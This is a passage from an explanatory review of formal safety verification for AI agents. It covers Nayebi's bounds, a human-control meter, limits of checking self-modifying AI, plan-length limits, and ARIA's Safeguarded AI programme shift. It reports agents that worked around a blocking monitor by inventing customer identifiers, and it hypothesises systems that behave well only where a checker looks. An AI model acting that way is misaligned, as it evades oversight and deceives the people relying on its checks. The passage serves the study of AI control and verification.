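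Nayebi's result for finite horizons is much more encouraging. Nayebi shows that a randomised algorithm can check whether an agent is safe for a chosen number of steps, in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the description of the agent and its environment. The number of steps must also be at most polynomial in that length. Because the description includes the environment, the engineer still needs a world model.

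The theorem relies on a checker that can tell whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero, which is a hard assumption to accept. An agent could guess a solution to a logical formula at random and misbehave if the guess is right. The checker would then have to determine whether the formula has any solution, and no known efficient algorithm can do that for every formula. A check based on sampled runs can realistically rule out only violations that are reasonably frequent.

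Nayebi also designs an agent with five separate objectives, in which obedience takes priority over the task. The bound on its probability of breaking the rules grows exponentially with the horizon. If the agent values each step 1% less than the one before, the bound contains a factor of 171 for 100 steps and 2.3 million for 1,000. This factor is the sum from the error recursion, with L = 1/0.99.

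The same design addresses gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). The agent must never choose an action that raises the expected reading more than doing nothing would. If the agent follows its other rules, the probability that the meter rises above λ within T steps is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). But λ can't be more than 1, so the bound, though correct, is at least 0.61 for a single step and 0.995 for 100 steps, which is too high to be useful. The meter is still a sensible way to include gradual harm in the model, if designers can work out how much each action should move it.

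Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers AI that rewrites itself. No general algorithm can tell whether a certified safety property of such an AI will survive its next change. Checking each new version may not help if the checks are limited. The paper proves that some systems can pass a limited check at every stage while violating the property throughout. For example, a system could behave well in every situation the checker examines and badly in others.

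A developer can avoid this by installing only changes that come with a full safety proof. That would block many harmless improvements, and in Gumbau Mezquita's view, such restrictions make the system less general. A grid controller doesn't need to be a general intelligence, so the loss may be minor.

### How long the verified plans are

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for agents based on language models. It reports that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while realistic software tasks may need hundreds. The 5-to-30 range comes from a single study of model checking, so it is only a rough guide.

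Other methods scale better but prove less. One program checks workflows with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but the developer must fix the workflow in advance, and most agents decide what to do as they go. Monitors that check each action before the agent carries it out can take milliseconds per rule, but they can't cover actions the agent hasn't chosen yet.

Agents already complete much longer tasks. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, work that would take people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Even at 100 lines per action, writing that much code would take 160 actions, not counting any testing or corrections.

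Blocking unsafe actions one at a time also doesn't ensure that an agent finishes its task safely. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of two open-weight models on simulated customer-service tasks. A monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one approach, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer identifiers. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from one study in one domain.

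A monitor can do better if it offers the agent another way to continue. In a different study, whenever the model generated a forbidden action, a program replaced it with a permitted one. GPT-5's compliance with the rules in the test rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The guarantee covered only the order of actions in fixed domains such as airline bookings.

A correct proof is also of little use if the specification is wrong. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated planning problems from ordinary language into a formal one. Its translations were grammatically valid 96% of the time but had the intended meaning only 25% of the time. A specially trained model got the meaning right 34% of the time. Newer models may do much better, but a verifier alone can't detect that a specification has the wrong meaning.

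### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has applied these ideas in its Safeguarded AI programme. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

By late November 2025, ARIA had cancelled a competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple, then the programme's director, as saying that ARIA would probably have selected no one. General-purpose models were improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would soon be available anyway. ARIA decided instead to broaden its verification tools, which had focused on controlling physical systems, to cover software, hardware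 and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026. ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to the verification tools. It also stopped counting on a timely international agreement about gatekeepers, which had become less likely, and turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

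ARIA's reasons were the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, so the change isn't evidence that the guarantees are impossible. The new focus partly avoids the horizon problem, because if an AI writes a firewall, the proof can cover the finished program instead of the hundreds of actions the AI took to write it. That proof can use induction and hold for every input, however long the firewall runs. But a firewall only keeps intruders out, so it doesn't limit the gradual harm an AI with authorised access to the grid could do.
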